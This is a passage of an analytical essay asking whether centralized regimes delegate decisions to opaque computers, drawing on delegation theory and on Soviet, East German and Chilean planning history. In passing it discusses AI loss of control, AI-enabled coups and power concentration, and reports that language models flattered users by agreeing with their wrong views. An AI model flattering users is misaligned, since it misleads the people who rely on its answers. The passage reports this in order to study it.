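# Do Centralized Regimes Embrace or Resist Delegating Decisions to Opaque Computer Systems?

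## What the question means and what theory predicts

Governments have always delegated decisions to ministries, armies, governors and state firms. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some have also tried to delegate them to computers. Among centralized governments, these attempts range from OGAS, a Soviet plan for a nationwide computer network to manage the economy, to the United Arab Emirates' plan to run half its government on AI agents. Such systems are of obvious use to a small leadership, which cannot handle a whole country's affairs by itself. But the leadership also has reason to be cautious, because whoever handles those affairs gains power over what it decides. Political scientists have modelled this problem for decades in cases where the delegates are people. Their models conflict and mostly leave out machines, but they are specific enough to extend to them.

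### Terms

A centralized regime is a government in which a small leadership decides without effective checks from courts, elections or a free press. Most such regimes are authoritarian. Chile under Salvador Allende was a democracy, but it belongs in the comparison because the state ran much of its industry. Authoritarian government is common. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* estimated that half the world's population lived in autocracies in 2005, and Democracy Without Borders gives the institute's latest estimate as 74 percent, or around 6 billion people. The institute's category is broad and includes India, so not all of these people live under a leadership as unchecked as China's.

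A computer system is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot check its outputs by following its reasoning. The cause may be its mathematics, its secrecy or its size. A planning model with thousands of equations can be opaque to a minister even if its author understands it. Current AI models are harder to follow, even for their makers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, because a model spreads information across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers also withhold much of what they know about training data and internal tests, so a government that buys a model usually knows less about it than the seller. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks under limited supervision, using tools such as databases or payment systems.

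Delegating a decision means letting someone or something else settle it. In decision support, a system informs or recommends, but a named human still decides. Decision support can turn into delegation without anyone changing the rules, and *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to explain how. After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted military orders delivered faster than the civil service could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. They rarely needed to forge anything, because an emperor with limited attention acted on what reached him first. This gave them much of the capacity to govern, even though the emperor kept the right to decide. Niu expects the same shift wherever software ranks the documents and drafts the decision, since approving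 a polished draft is easier than reconstructing the record behind it.

Niu also tested part of the argument on data from many countries for 2016 to 2024, and found that more capable and more digitized states had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This could be because their administrations absorb failures out of public view, but it could equally be because better administrations have fewer failures. The argument therefore depends more on the historical mechanism than on the statistics.

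Override is the power to cancel or change a system's decision, and the practical ability to use that power. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that humans be able to disregard and override the outputs of high-risk systems. A clerk who has ten seconds per case and no access to the underlying file has the formal power to override but not the practical ability.

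"Control" can mean political control, which is a ruler's hold over subordinates and the population, or control over the system, which is the ability of humans to direct, correct and stop a machine. A ruler who replaces a wavering police command with software may gain political control but lose control over the system if nobody can correct the software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes politics as a contest in which citizens restrict a government's options by voting and governments restrict citizens' options by limiting speech. AI in the hands of those in power tilts that contest whether or not they keep control over the system.

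Two dangers correspond to the two kinds of control. Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting power that others can no longer check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this can happen while the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend. It adds that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that one must also explain why the usual means of correction fail. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that matters. Official definitions of it vary in strictness. The International AI Safety Report's definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it be "extremely costly or impossible". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization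 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The EU definition suits a comparison of governments better because it covers a ministry that cannot switch off its own software.

### Principals and agents

Economists and political scientists treat delegation as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, anyone or anything that carries it out for the principal. The agent knows things the principal does not, may have different goals, and takes effort to monitor.

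In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) examined whether the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory still hold when the agent is an AI system. Most do, in altered form. The principal still cannot observe how the agent reaches its results, and with deep learning even trained administrators struggle to find out. A machine has no self-interest, but its outputs can still depart from the principal's goals because of biased data or a badly specified objective. The assumption that the principal holds the bargaining power is the least secure, because governments often depend on outside vendors and cannot easily take the task back once they have let their own experts go. Wuttke and his co-authors connect this to what earlier scholars named the competence-control dilemma, in which principals look for capable agents but find it hard to monitor or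 overrule agents far more capable than themselves.

They identify three difficulties: whether the principal can understand a decision, whether the delegation can be reversed, and whether anyone can challenge the result. Their survey experiment in Britain, on tax, welfare and bail decisions, found that descriptions of efficient AI services raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. The respondents were citizens of a democracy, where the public is the ultimate principal. In a centralized regime the principal is the leadership, which may see no harm in a system that citizens cannot challenge but has every reason to object to one that it cannot itself understand or withdraw.

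Such a regime also has a long chain of principals and agents, from the leader through ministers and provincial officials down to clerks. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses placing AI agents under a duty of loyalty to their principal, like the duty a trustee owes. That duty doesn't settle whether an AI agent in a ministry should be loyal to the minister, who gives the daily instructions, or to the leader, who wants to know what the minister is doing.

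### Loyalty against competence

Autocrats often surround themselves with mediocrities, and one explanation is the loyalty-competence trade-off, in which able subordinates are more dangerous. Egorov and Sonin (2026) model this reasoning formally in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* In each period, the ruler does not know whether he is vulnerable. He can choose a safe policy, which always protects him but requires some sacrifice, or a risky one, which requires none but topples him if he is vulnerable. He therefore hires an adviser to assess the danger. The adviser's competence is the accuracy of this assessment, which ranges from a coin toss to certainty. The adviser may secretly favour the opposition. If he is competent, he knows when a false assurance would topple the ruler and can time his betrayal. An incompetent adviser cannot tell whether betrayal would succeed, so he stays loyal but gives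 poor advice.

Repression makes this trade-off worse over time. A ruler with a record of killing opponents is more likely to be killed after losing power, so loyalty matters more with each round of repression. Egorov and Sonin cite five empirical studies that found the trade-off in different settings.

The claim has critics. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that choosing a competent general uses up none of a ruler's resources, while giving him troops and money does, so a worried ruler should hire the able general and give him a smaller army. They cite the fate of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran-Iraq War as evidence. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which the deputy may seize power. In this model, inept rulers such as Idi Amin in Uganda hire no deputy, most rulers choose one of middling ability,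 and only very able rulers, such as Atatürk, can risk hiring very able deputies.

Replacing a human adviser with software could give a ruler accurate advice without the risk that the adviser will betray him, because software has no career to advance under the next government. This should appeal most to the most repressive rulers, who have had to put up with the worst human advice. But the engineers who build and maintain the software do have careers, and one who understands it can betray the ruler as an able adviser could. The usual means of discipline also stop working. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler learns afterwards what the adviser knew and pays him only if he reported it honestly, but a machine does not respond to pay. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because nobody can jail a machine or move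 it by appeals to party and nation. That argument holds only if the machine departs from its instructions in ways that matter. If it does not, its immunity to bribes and ideology is an advantage to the ruler.

### What repression hides from the ruler

Frightened subjects hide their opinions, so a ruler who represses more knows less about the danger he faces. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. For example, in December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu was visibly shocked when a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered his speech, and he was dead within four days.

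Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, asked whether the conclusion follows. In their model repression has two effects. It makes security forces cheaper to mobilize, which protects the ruler, and it makes public support less believable. Let *a* be the chance, before anyone speaks, that the ruler is popular, and *q* the chance that the subjects of an unpopular ruler pretend to support him. After a show of support, the chance that he really is popular is

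*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*).

Suppose *a* is 40 percent and the opposition will rise if it thinks the ruler is less than 70 percent likely to be popular. Under mild repression, with *q* at 25 percent, applause raises the chance that he is popular to 73 percent, and the opposition stays at home. Under heavy repression, with *q* at 90 percent, applause raises it only to 43 percent, and the opposition will rise unless troops are out. The ruler must either pay for troops he may not need or gamble on the applause. Gehlbach and colleagues find that very repressive rulers mobilize troops, moderately repressive ones sometimes gamble and lose, and mildly repressive ones face no dilemma. Partly managed elections ease the problem by giving the opposition a more credible signal, which can lead a ruler to repress more.

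In the model, a popular ruler survives any challenge, so one who knew he was popular would never pay for troops. The theory therefore predicts strong demand for surveillance and prediction that could reveal true opinion, though private knowledge would not reassure the opposition as an election result can. Whether AI can supply accurate predictions is less certain, because repression also distorts the data it learns from. The simulation results in Gomes (2026) similarly depend on how well surveillance works. Deep autocracy and rapid AI progress can coexist if it works well, but deeper autocracy goes with declining technology and output if it works badly. Niu cites research from 2023 showing that language models agreed with users' stated views even when those views were wrong, because training had rewarded answers that human raters liked. A ruler who consults such a model can therefore still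 hear what he wants to hear, even though fear does not shape its answers.

### Guardians

The guardianship dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also depose the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev note that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. But they think the usual logic is flawed, because a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies.

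Putting invented numbers into their model shows why. Suppose full power is worth 1 to a general, his present position is worth 0.4, and attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.1. His army is twice as strong as the palace guard, so a coup succeeds two times in three. If the enemy is weak and he would beat it two times in three, loyalty is worth 0.27 to him and a coup 0.34, so he attempts one. If the enemy is strong and he would beat it only one time in five, those values fall to 0.08 and 0.03, so he stays loyal. A ruler who knows the size of the threat can set the army's budget accordingly. The dilemma returns when the army knows more about the threat than the ruler does.

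Armies can also betray a ruler by declining to fight. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to fight for the old one.

Automated forces would appeal strongly to a ruler because they would not refuse to fire on a crowd out of sympathy or concern for their own future. The danger to the ruler would instead come from whoever can give them orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI-controlled militaries could make coups more likely, and names foreign enemies, staff of the companies that build the systems, and leaders already in office as possible plotters. McMahon and Slantchev's result suggests a further risk if only a few technicians can interpret an opaque system that estimates threats, because they would know more than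 the ruler about the threats the ruler faces.

### An illustration

These models mostly leave aside the conflict between preventing corruption and avoiding hidden failures. In an example with invented numbers, an official makes 100 decisions. He gets 80 right, each worth 1 to the ruler, and diverts 10 for private gain, each of which loses the ruler 1. The ruler nets 70. A machine would get 85 right and divert none, but each batch of 100 carries a probability *p* of a hidden failure that loses the ruler 1,000. The machine is worth 85 − 1,000*p* on average, so the ruler gains from replacing the official only if *p* is below 1.5 percent.

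The official loses his 10 diverted decisions whatever *p* is, so he will resist the machine equally hard whether or not the ruler should adopt it. The ruler should adopt it if *p* is 1 percent, which makes it worth 75, but not if *p* is 3 percent, which makes it worth 55. The ruler therefore cannot learn anything about *p* from the official's objections. A short trial would not help much either, because a machine exactly at the 1.5 percent limit would get through 100 batches without a failure about 22 percent of the time.

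The ruler can accept a higher *p*, up to 3 percent, if humans can override the machine and catch half its failures before they do damage. However, the official whom the machine displaces may be the person best able to catch them.

### Questions for each case

In any actual case, then, one has to ask whose decisions the machine would replace, since those people have reasons to oppose it however well it works. One also has to ask who can check its output, and whether they answer to the ruler, to the ministry under scrutiny or to a supplier. It matters, too, who has the legal authority and enough time to override it. Outside pressure to adopt it, such as from a military rival or a failing economy, also matters because a ruler who expects to lose without the machine will accept a much larger *p*.

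## The Soviet Union: computers for economic planning

The Soviet state owned almost all industry and decided each year what it should produce. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee in Moscow, did most of this work. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) describes how officials set a target output for each good, estimated the available inputs, and drew up balance sheets that specified what every factory would receive and had to make. An error in one sheet spread to others because one factory's output was the next one's input. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) reports that by 1960 some 3 million officials were trying to keep track of these flows.

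Soviet scientists proposed two ways to hand part of economic planning to machines: a mathematical method for finding the best possible plan, and a national computer network to gather the data and do the calculations. The leadership spent billions of roubles on computers but adopted neither proposal for the economy as a whole.

### Kantorovich's optimal plan

In 1938, engineers from a plywood trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematics professor in Leningrad, how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines that worked at different speeds. They wanted to peel as much wood as possible while keeping the five kinds in fixed proportions. Kantorovich's solution was an early form of linear programming, a method for maximizing or minimizing a total within limits, such as available machine hours, when both the total and the resources used are proportional to the amounts produced.

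Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two machines peel two kinds of wood, A and B, and the plant needs equal amounts of each. In a shift, the first machine can peel 10 units of either, and the second can peel 20 units of A or 40 of B. If each machine peels equal amounts of A and B, the plant gets about 18 units of each. The best plan yields 20 of each. The first machine peels 10 units of A, and the second spends half the shift on each kind, peeling 10 units of A and 20 of B.

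The calculation also yields a price for each kind of wood. The second machine makes two fewer units of B for every extra unit of A, so A is worth twice as much as B. Kantorovich called these prices resolving multipliers, and economists now call them shadow prices. They let each foreman find the right task on his own. At prices of 2 for A and 1 for B, the first machine earns 20 a shift from A and 10 from B, so its foreman chooses A. The second machine earns 40 either way, so its foreman can peel whatever mix the plant needs. But if a pricing office sets both prices at 1, the second foreman will peel only B, and the plant will get no more than 10 units of A. Since the plant needs equal amounts of A and B, its useful output falls by at least half.

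Kantorovich concluded that an optimal plan is inseparable from its prices, and he wanted Gosplan to apply the method to the whole country. In practice, ministries and planners bargained over quantities, and the state fixed prices without regard to scarcity. Under optimal planning, the leadership would still choose the mix of final goods, but the calculation would determine what each factory should make and what every input was worth. A planner could not check these prices by adding up a balance sheet, because each price would depend on what every factory in the country could produce.

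### Why planners rejected computed prices

Kantorovich finished a book-length proposal in 1942, and Gosplan condemned it the next year. Marxist economists held that the labour needed to make a good determines its value. Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, identify two conflicts with this doctrine. Kantorovich's shadow prices measured scarcity, and orthodox Marxists regarded prices that departed from labour value as a capitalist device. Some of his models also treated labour as one input among several, alongside machines and energy. Uchoa and Sadykov concede that the objections had some basis, because a shadow price is very close to the rival, marginalist concept of value. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) adds that the Western economists Tjalling Koopmans and Robert Dorfman credited Kantorovich with priority in the field because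 he had given shadow prices an economic interpretation.

That interpretation was dangerous in Moscow. Kantorovich recalled that a statistician at the 1943 meeting associated the word "optimum" with "the fascist Pareto", an Italian economist, Boldyrev and Düppe (2020) report in *Programming the USSR*. According to Uchoa and Sadykov, officials privately discussed whether to arrest Kantorovich. In 1944 Vladimir Starovsky, head of the state statistical agency, wrote to him that Gosplan had no practical use for his suggestions, and Kantorovich went back to mathematics.

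In 1954, after Stalin's death, a vice-rector of Leningrad University wrote to the premier and promised that Kantorovich's methods would raise national output by 50 to 70 percent. Starovsky and a Gosplan economist rejected the idea again. They cited the labour theory of value and argued that a national calculation would need more information and computing power than anyone had. They accepted the method for transport and for cutting materials such as steel, but not for determining what those materials were worth.

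The practical objection was a strong one. A detailed national plan would need hundreds of thousands of shadow prices, and Gardner judged in 1990 that computers still could not store and process all the data. Uchoa and Sadykov note that industry now routinely solves problems with very large numbers of variables, but planners would still need accurate figures on what each factory can do, and faster computers do not supply them.

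Even inside a single factory, the best solution could conflict with the plan. In 1948 and 1949 Kantorovich's colleague Viktor Zalgaller applied the method to metal cutting at the Egorov railway-car plant in Leningrad. The Russian outlet NeMoskva (2026) reports that a railway-car plant used 4 percent more of its metal in 1949 and nearly lost its bonus because it produced too little scrap to meet its target. The following year the authorities demanded another 4 percent, which would have meant using 101 percent of the metal, and the plant needed a paper from the Academy of Sciences to explain that this was impossible. Gardner, relying on the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, gives a harsher account in which the plant halved its scrap, local steelworks ran short of scrap metal, and party officials summoned Kantorovich for alleged sabotage. In that account, the military rescued him because it needed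 him for its atomic programme.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because a plant that raises its metal use from 93 to 97 percent cuts its scrap from 7 to 3 percent. Both versions are anecdotes told long afterwards, but Kantorovich's preface to a 1951 book on cutting confirms that the Egorov plant was the main site of the work. Scrap had a target because other factories' plans depended on it, so a manager who used metal more efficiently could miss the scrap target and then face a higher target the next year. Managers therefore had reason to avoid optimization whether a person or a machine did the calculating.

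Kantorovich renamed the multipliers "objectively determined valuations" and presented them as consistent with Marx. In 1959 he finally published his book. Vershik (2007), in *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming*, recalls that at about that time the authorities asked Kantorovich to work out taxi fares, apparently as a test. More than 600 people attended a conference on mathematics in economics in 1960, and Kantorovich shared the Lenin Prize in 1965. But Boldyrev and Düppe found that his group's theory of optimal growth never got beyond the Academy of Sciences, even though the leadership wanted growth.

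### Kitov's proposal

Two men who wanted to connect the country's computers also attended the 1960 conference. One was Anatoly Kitov, an engineer colonel who specialised in military computing. In January 1959 he had written to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that the state manage the economy with computers and eventually link the large ones in a single network. Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, believes Kitov was the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use. Leonid Brezhnev, then the party secretary responsible for science, received the letter favourably, and a government commission endorsed it. In October the government ordered a computing centre for Gosplan, but not the network.

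Kitov also proposed a way to pay for a network. Military computers were little used in peacetime, so he suggested that the armed forces build a chain of underground centres that would process economic data until a war began. The military refused because, according to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, it did not want to combine military and civilian functions in its own facilities. The party expelled Kitov and the army discharged him, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*. The armed forces objected to sharing computers rather than to using them, and had run their own computing centre since 1954.

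### What Glushkov's network would have changed

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962. His design later became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "All-State Automated System". It called for a computing centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local points at factories and other important sites, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. These would communicate over telephone lines, and any local point could reach any other. Glushkov also wanted the network to handle electronic payments and eventually replace money. He estimated that without it the planning bureaucracy would grow almost fortyfold by 1980. Based on Reynolds's figure of 3 million officials, that would be about 120 million people, or roughly the whole working population.

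Under the existing system, a factory reported to its ministry, and the ministry negotiated with Gosplan. Each had reason to ask for more than it needed. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a study by an outside contractor, explains that factories had to request metals 125 days before the start of the year, although most received their own orders only about a month before it. Factories therefore guessed how much they would need and added a safety margin.

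Suppose that a ministry's factories need 100 tonnes of steel and already hold 15 unreported tonnes. The ministry asks for 120 tonnes. Gosplan suspects padding and grants 105, which leaves the ministry with a reserve of 20. The ministry can use this reserve to cover a failed delivery or to do another ministry a favour. If Gosplan can read the factories' stock records directly through the network, it will grant 85 tonnes, leaving no reserve. The numbers are invented, but deliveries often did fail, so a ministry could be worse off with the network even if its officials were honest.

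A manager could still enter false figures, but the CIA study points out that a false figure in a shared database either contradicts other entries or spreads into later calculations, and that a factory could less easily blame an arithmetic mistake. Ministries would also have lost some control over their factories, because factories under different ministries could contact each other without going through Moscow.

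Glushkov's network would have replaced the ministries as the channel for information before it took over any formal decisions. Supporters of computerized management disagreed about how far to go beyond that. According to the CIA study, many expected computers to suggest the best decisions or even make them.

### The refusal of 1970

In 1963 the party and government approved the first experiments with computers in factory management and planned a state network of computing centres. Both Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration wanted to run the network. The statistical office had a claim because it had been setting up punched-card stations in the main cities since 1960, but other users thought both agencies' interests were too narrow. An analysis from 1964 to 1966 also found that the necessary hardware did not exist.

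Interest revived at the end of the decade. ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, began operating in 1969, and TheArticle credits Soviet awareness of it with giving Glushkov another chance. Gilbey (2016), reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters's history of the project, suggests instead that ARPANET doomed the more rigid Soviet design. That is hard to reconcile with the timing, because Soviet agencies had obstructed the network for years before ARPANET existed. The party leaders also wanted better information for themselves. Pivovarov (2023), a Russian archival study of the Central Committee's computing centre, dates the decision to build it to late 1969 or early 1970.

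Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. Reynolds recounts that Brezhnev, by then general secretary, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised their backing but were both absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, proposed instead to install computers at important production sites without linking them, and his proposal prevailed.

Some accounts say that the Party Congress of 1971 endorsed only local management systems, but the CIA study says that it backed OGAS, at least as a concept. Either way, it made little difference to the budget. RAND, an American research institute that followed Soviet computing, noted that the five-year plan adopted in November did not reflect the congress's emphasis on computers. Glushkov himself was now calling an overall network premature. He may have been conceding that the hardware was not ready,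 or trying to protect what was left of his project.

### What the state installed instead

The state did fund separate systems for individual factories and ministries. The CIA study puts this spending at 1 billion roubles for the five years to 1970. It reached 3 to 5 billion in the first half of the 1970s and 6 billion in the second half, and the projection for 1981–85 was 11 billion. Official statistics showed 3,672 enterprise management systems by the end of 1985. They covered 8.4 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises, but about a third of those with more than 500 employees.

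Most of these systems did bookkeeping, which sped up existing paperwork but left factory management largely unchanged. A television plant in Lviv tried to plan its supplies to the minute, but the supply system planned deliveries only to within three or four months, so the plant lost about as much working time as before. A radio factory in Barnaul sent its ministry accurate computer reports on what it needed, but the ministry kept cutting its requests. Other ministries insisted on plans that computer calculations had shown to be impossible. In these cases officials received the computer's results and overrode them, sometimes only because everyone padded their requests.

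Gosplan went further with computers than most of the bodies it supervised. Within ten years its computing centre employed about a thousand people, and many of its best specialists came from the military. It bought British machines when Soviet ones weren't powerful enough. The centre's main achievement was calculating inter-branch balances, which show how much of each industry's output every other industry uses. If making a tonne of machinery takes half a tonne of steel, and making a tonne of steel wears out a hundredth of a tonne of machinery, a computer can calculate how much of each the economy must make to deliver a given amount to final users. From 1975 the centre ran the calculations for all state plans on computers, but it never completed a larger system meant to automate planning over every time horizon.

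An inter-branch balance tests whether a plan is consistent but does not find the best plan, and using one did not require planners to accept new prices. Officials still set the targets and could change them when the calculations showed that the plan was inconsistent. Gosplan thus adopted computers for decision support, as defined earlier, but declined to delegate decisions to them.

### Why the network failed

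Gerovitch and Peters both emphasize politics. Peters blames Soviet institutions' unregulated competition for resources. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes Gerovitch as writing that the reformers relied on "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Each agency reshaped the project to suit itself. Maceviciute (2017), who worked with Soviet information systems in the late 1970s and 1980s, reviewed Peters's *How not to network a nation* and recognized his description of ministries, the military and party factions working against one another inside a supposedly unified hierarchy.

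The pattern of adoption supports the view that managers resisted systems that could expose what they hid from ministries. Between 1981 and 1985, the state installed an average of 520 systems a year to control industrial processes, such as a furnace or a chemical line, but only 180 a year to manage enterprises, although both kinds depended on the same computer industry. A ministry would learn little from a furnace's control system about how much steel the manager had hidden. The comparison is imperfect because running a furnace also depends less on whether suppliers deliver on time.

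Cost was a weaker reason for not building OGAS than it seems. Reynolds reports that OGAS would have cost 20 billion roubles over thirty years and required 300,000 operators. The CIA study puts expected spending on all Soviet computing between 1966 and 1985 at 24.5 billion. Glushkov's estimate for OGAS could have been far too low, as estimates for unbuilt systems often are. Even so, the leadership was willing to spend on this scale, and chose to spend the money on mostly unconnected computers.

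Weak hardware was a more serious obstacle. In energy ministry data for 1977 to 1983, mainframes averaged about 200 hours between failures, so a network of 20,000 such machines would have had about 100 failures an hour. Telephone lines were poor, and most manufacturers serviced only a minority of the computers they sold. However, the CIA study concludes that incentives mattered more. By the 1980s, users no longer named hardware and software as their main problem, and Soviet organizations were using less than half the capacity of the computers they had.

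Even with good computers, Soviet planners would have had trouble with bad data. Said mentions a Soviet researcher who spent 90 percent of his time cleaning data. Gosplan usually set each new target by adding to the last result, so factories hid how much they could produce to avoid harder plans. Managers did this partly out of fear and partly because their bonuses depended on the targets. Planners therefore faced a version of the dictator's dilemma that concerned production instead of popularity. A network would have exposed some of the false figures, but managers would still have had a reason to supply them.

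Economists who favoured more freedom for enterprises objected for a different reason: they thought OGAS would entrench central command. *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) describes the network as the technological alternative and successor to the reforms of 1965, which had tried and failed to loosen central control. Opponents of calculating the whole economy in Moscow called the idea "computomania". Their criticism was serious, but there is little sign that it decided the matter in 1970. Garbuzov's counterproposal kept the existing planning bureaucracy, so it was no closer than OGAS to what these economists wanted.

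Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, attributes the wider Soviet failure in computing to centralized innovation. He contrasts Zelenograd, where the state directed electronics research, with Silicon Valley, where many firms tried different approaches. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that central planners can run standardized operations but lack the local knowledge to cope when nobody knows which technology will work. This fits the history of Soviet hardware, where the state settled on copying foreign computers, which reduced the risk of failure but kept its industry behind. Frey's account is less helpful in explaining why the Politburo would not connect those computers in a network. Peters's account explains this better, because he blames too little cooperation among institutions that were central only in name. According to MIT Press Bookstore's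 summary of his *How Not to Network a Nation*, ARPANET itself grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research.

The opponents of OGAS may have been both self-interested and right that it would not work. Reynolds doubts that early mainframes could have handled so much data, and nobody ran a regional trial large enough to find out. The Politburo could have overruled the ministries, just as it had forced through the space programme. But wasted steel was visible mainly to the people who wasted it, unlike a failed rocket, which the whole world could see. The leaders also needed the ministries to run the economy while any new system was being built.

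By the 1980s Soviet engineers were designing networks with the opposite purpose, including one planned by the Academy of Sciences' computing centre in Novosibirsk that would keep data at the lower levels and limit what flowed upward. The CIA study predicted that both senior officials and factory managers would resist such systems, because officials might fear losing control over the factories and managers might suspect a covert attempt to supervise them more closely. Mikhail Gorbachev's government ordered more personal computers anyway. The study expected some managers to use them to improve production and others to "find new ways to beat the system".

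## East Germany and Chile: cybernetic planning adopted and dropped

Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves by feedback, whether they are machines, animals or economies. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the chosen setting and turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference.

Soviet scientists who wanted to run the economy this way never won lasting support from Soviet leaders, and the Politburo turned down OGAS in 1970. In East Germany and Chile, the leader himself took up such ideas. Walter Ulbricht, who headed East Germany's ruling Socialist Unity Party, made cybernetics part of official doctrine in the 1960s. Salvador Allende, whom Chilean voters elected president in 1970, backed a computer system for managing state-owned industry. The East German party later repudiated the doctrine, whereas Chile's system ended when the military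 overthrew Allende's government.

### Cybernetics as East German doctrine

Communist philosophers at first rejected cybernetics because it came from America, described people and machines in the same terms, and used self-correcting models of the economy that looked like a defence of the market. Soviet hostility eased after 1954, and Georg Klaus, a logician who had survived the Dachau concentration camp, tried to make the subject respectable in East Germany. *The Introduction of Cybernetics in the GDR* (Segal, 2021) describes an article Klaus published in 1958 in *Einheit*, the party's theoretical journal, in which the word "cybernetics" appears only after seven pages on Marx and the Soviet Union. By 1961 Klaus was arguing that cybernetics confirmed dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, which holds that societies develop through conflict, above all between classes.

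Economic trouble gave politicians a reason to listen. In *Red Helmsman*, Baker (2011) explains that an uprising in June 1953 had made the leadership afraid to raise work quotas again, and skilled workers kept leaving for West Germany. Planners could neither predict how many workers they would have nor demand more from those who stayed. The Berlin Wall stopped the exodus in 1961 but did not end the crisis. In 1963 Ulbricht's government introduced the New Economic System to make industry more efficient without bringing back markets.

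The reformers treated each state-owned firm as a "black box", meaning a system that an observer judges only by its inputs and outputs. The association supervising a group of firms would set targets and offer incentives, and the managers would decide how to organize production. The East German planners would therefore have deliberately stopped monitoring operations inside firms, which Glushkov's network would have let Moscow do in Soviet factories. Their plan delegated decisions to managers and technical specialists, and did not need a computer to make any. Baker notes that it was even supposed to reduce calculation at the centre.

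In 1965 Klaus and Gerda Schnauß went further, applying the sampling theorem of communications engineering to how often the head of an industrial association should intervene. Under this theorem, an observer can reconstruct a fluctuating signal by measuring it more than twice in each of its fastest cycles. If a factory's output rises and falls over ten days, its supervisor must therefore check it more often than every five days. Checking less often would miss changes, and checking much more often would create needless paperwork. The calculation assumes that someone already knows how fast output fluctuates. It also assumes that the factory reports its output honestly, which had not been the case in Soviet industry.

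Ulbricht told the party congress of January 1963 that cybernetics deserved particular support, and party language soon changed. Baker found that nearly every issue of *Einheit* from then until 1971 carried an article on the cybernetics of the planned economy. A 1968 article in *Neuer Weg*, a journal for party officials, recommended thinking in systems and models as a basic method of planning and leadership, including inside the party. Economists replaced organization charts, which put the planning commission at the top, with circuit diagrams that could show the commission in a bottom corner. At the 1971 congress, Harry Tisch, the party chief in Rostock, got a laugh by describing a dissertation that treated a ship as a "social system" instead of a means of transport.

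Industry changed less than the language did. Baker cites the historian Jeffrey Kopstein's finding that middle and lower managers mostly ridiculed cybernetics, because few could see how it applied to production. According to Segal, hundreds of young people trained in the subject through exchanges with the Soviet Union but found no use for it when they came home. Computers were also scarce. In 1962 economic planners in Rostock, an important industrial centre, had access to only one. The CIA's *The Prussian Heresy* (1970) estimated that East Germany had about a tenth as many computers as West Germany. It added that the political changes in question did not require computers, and that a government could install thousands of them without making those changes.

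In October 1968 Ulbricht told the Central Committee that by 1980 automation would extend to mental work connected with decision-making, planning and management. He also warned that the state could not simply add new equipment to its existing procedures, as Soviet ministries were doing with their computers. His warning implied that many party officials would have to work differently or be replaced.

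### The argument about the party's leading role

East German cybernetics was vague about who would choose society's goals. In 1962 Johannes Rudolf, who directed the Institute for Economic Planning, described the economy as a control loop in which statistics and accounts measured production, and laws, wages, prices and plans corrected it. The loop served the building of socialism and followed what Rudolf called the law of planned proportional development, but he did not say who would interpret that law when experts disagreed.

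The party justified its leading role by claiming that Marxism-Leninism gave it a scientific understanding of history. Segal thinks Klaus cast doubt on that role by proposing to treat the party as a learning system. Officials had noticed a similar attitude among engineers. According to a 1966 article in *Neuer Weg*, some scientists and technicians were so impressed by the worldwide technical revolution that they failed to recognize the party as its leading force. Criticism of such views grew sharper after Soviet-led troops crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia in August 1968. That September, participants at a conference of the law journal *Staat und Recht* attacked the idea that a political system generates its own goals.

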